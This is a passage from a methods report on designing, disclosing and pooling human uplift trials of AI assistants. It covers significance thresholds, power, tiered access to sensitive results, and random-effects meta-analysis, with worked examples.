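The guidelines' most contestable proposal is a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. Its purpose is to prevent false discoveries in a young field where researchers have many ways to analyse their data. The cost is that trials need about 70% more people to have the same chance of detecting a real effect. The table shows that chance if the assistant truly raises the pass rate from 40% to 52%:

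| People in the trial | Threshold of 0.05 | Threshold of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 (the median in the RAND interviews) | 25% | 6% |
| 200 (the invented trial) | 40% | 14% |
| 540 | 80% | 50% |
| 900 | 95% | 80% |

A trial with 110 people would pass the stricter threshold only if its measured gain was at least about 26 points, more than twice the true effect. If journals published only the results that passed, the published results would greatly exaggerate the effect.

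Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials the size of the invented one. The assistant adds 12 points in 200 of them and has no effect in the other 800. With a significance threshold of 0.05, the researchers would detect about 80 of the real effects and report 40 false ones. With a threshold of 0.005, they would detect about 27 real effects and report 4 false ones. The stricter threshold may be worthwhile for claims about productivity, but it is a bad choice for dangerous capabilities because it would miss about 173 of the 200 assistants that help.

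Two well-known results would also fail to meet the threshold. The slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial has a p-value of about 0.03, and the lower quiz scores in Anthropic's experiment with programmers have a p-value of 0.010. Kelly and colleagues would allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. But only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had more than 1,000 people in total.

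The guidelines' other advice on statistics is better suited to small trials. They recommend treating p-values as a matter of degree and always reporting the effect with its interval, which leaves little need for a fixed threshold.

### Secrecy and independent review

Developers leave out details for security and commercial reasons. Expert D in the RAND interviews said a developer's report often doesn't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in depth.

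Little of this information is dangerous to publish. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, lists three things that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with safety-critical information, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test questions that could leak into models' training data. The guidance does not list the length of a study or the number of participants.

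The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested tiered access, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail. For a study of biological attack planning, the tiers could be:

| Audience | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Participants' numbers and backgrounds, time allowed, comparison, model version, whether filters were on, results with intervals |
| Vetted researchers | Grading guide, anonymised scores and analysis code |
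| A government institute or other secure reviewer | Full tasks, plans and conversations |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends a similar arrangement, in which the developer gives the sensitive details to an independent third party and includes that party's statement in its report. This is much better than asking readers to trust the developer, but readers then have to trust the reviewer. The statement should therefore specify what the reviewer saw, whether they reran the analysis and who paid them. A favourable statement is weak evidence if the developer could have suppressed an unfavourable one. In METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, the evaluators saw internal evidence that the company then redacted, so outsiders could read METR's judgement but not check it.

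Kelly and colleagues describe four levels of transparency: disclosing what the researchers did, sharing the data and materials, having someone verify them, and repeating the analysis or study. They argue for going beyond disclosure because errors are common, citing research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code. Each of the first three levels builds on the one before, which suits ordinary research, but for dangerous subjects an auditor could verify confidential data without making it public.

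Before a study starts, outside researchers can also negotiate the right to publish its results. Paskov and colleagues note that this depends on bargaining power, which a team may lack if it needs the developer's model. Expert A recommended an advisory board, which can help decide what is too dangerous to publish, as experts did for the Active Site trial. The board should include people who want the results published as well as security specialists, because security specialists have more to lose from a leak than from excessive secrecy.

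### Random-effects meta-analysis

Once several trials have reported enough detail, researchers can combine them in a meta-analysis. The simplest kind assumes that every trial estimates the same effect and that their results differ only by chance. A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effect to differ between studies:

result of a study = average effect + that study's own deviation + sampling error

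The standard deviation of the true effects across studies is called τ (tau). If a study's standard error is s, its weight in the average is 1 / (s² + τ²). When τ is small, large trials count much more than small ones. When τ is large, the weights are nearly equal, because even a large trial measures the effect in only one setting.

Suppose five trials of AI assistants find gains of 2, 6, 12, 18 and 22 percentage points, each with a standard error of 4. The average gain is 12. The results have a variance of 68, and sampling error accounts for 4² = 16 of it. The remaining 52 is the estimate of τ², the variance of the true effects across trials, so τ is about 7 points.

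| What the interval describes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| The effect, if it is the same in every study | +8 to +16 |
| The average effect, if effects differ | +2 to +22 |
| The true effect in the next study | −10 to +34 |

The last row is a prediction interval, calculated as 12 ± 2.78 × √(52 + 68/5), where 2.78 replaces 1.96 because there are only five studies. This row is the most useful one for an employer about to introduce an assistant, because the firm resembles the next study more than the average of the previous ones. Readers often mistake the second row for the third. The 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gave a narrow interval for the average gain from generative AI, but the results of individual experiments varied far more.

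### What one trial says about the next

A single trial can't reveal τ, because there is nothing to compare it with. Most researchers then report only the trial's own interval, which amounts to assuming that τ is zero if readers apply the result elsewhere. A reanalysis of METR's early-2025 trial instead borrowed plausible values of τ from collections of medical and economics trials. The ranges below convert its results into percentage changes in the time developers take with AI:

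| Source of the variation | Average effect across possible studies | Result of a new study, before its own sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical trials | −37% to +132% | −58% to +230% |
| Economics trials | −56% to +193% | −71% to +351% |

The chance that AI slows developers down on average was 79% with the medical variation and 72% with the economics variation. Even without accounting for any improvement in AI since the trial, these ranges are so wide that another well-run trial of the same tools could have found a large speed-up without contradicting METR's result.

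The reanalysis hardly changes the estimate for METR's own developers and tasks, which remains a slowdown of about 19%. Its ranges are only as reliable as the variation borrowed from economics and medicine. The economics figures come from just six meta-analyses, and the effects of drugs on patients may not vary as much as the effects of AI on working time. According to the reanalysis, the ranges may be too narrow, because AI assists with some tasks and does others entirely. The exact ranges therefore deserve little weight, but the general warning about relying on one trial is sound.

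### Why pooling is harder for LLMs

In medicine, the trials in a meta-analysis usually test the same drug or similar ones. Uplift studies differ in their models, comparisons, users and tasks all at once. In the invented example earlier, the assistant's apparent effect ranged from −8 to +27 points across five comparisons, depending on what the controls had. The average of the five is 8.4 points, but that doesn't tell us the assistant's effect relative to any particular control. The effects vary because the controls differ, and summarizing that variation as a large τ would hide its cause.

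Results also become outdated. Expert D pointed out that people become more familiar with LLMs within six months, so repeating a study with the same group would give a different answer even if the model hadn't changed. Researchers can't simply rerun a human study on the latest model, as they can with a benchmark, because they have to recruit new participants.

Giving older studies less weight can allow for ageing. Suppose the effect of leading models drifts unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 8 points after one year. A two-year-old result with a standard error of 4 points then has an effective standard error of √(4² + 2 × 8²) = 12 points as an estimate of today's effect. It should get one-ninth of the weight it had when it was new.

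In a living systematic review, medical researchers add each new trial to a meta-analysis as it appears. This approach would suit uplift studies, especially now that AI agents can do much of the searching and data extraction, as they did for Vaccaro and colleagues. But a new drug trial usually makes an existing estimate more precise, whereas a new uplift trial often tests a different model. A living review of uplift should therefore show results by model, comparison and date instead of leading with one average. It would also need the results that companies keep private, or it would be biased towards what they choose to publish.

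Shared tasks would make results easier to compare. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that organisations could jointly develop a library of tasks, with large economies of scale. Each study could then include two or three common tasks alongside its own. If uplift on the common tasks rose from one study to the next, the rise could still come from differences in users or comparisons, but not from differences in tasks. The main risks are that the tasks leak into training data and that researchers settle on what is easy to measure instead of what matters.

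Researchers could also model uplift as a function of how capable the AI is:

uplift = a + b × capability score + c × type of comparison + d × users' skill + the study's own deviation

Such a model could predict uplift for a system that nobody has tested on people. But with few studies, it can't separate causes that change together. Suppose better LLMs add 8 points to uplift between 2024 and 2026, but control groups switch from plain search to search with AI summaries, which lowers uplift by 5 points. Measured uplift rises by 3 points, and a model fitted without the comparison term would greatly underestimate the effect of capability.

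Trials that randomly assign people to an older or a newer model avoid this problem, because both groups do the same tasks at the same time. Pooling the differences between the two groups across such trials would show how much extra help people get from a more capable model. Researchers would have to run these trials while the older models are still available.
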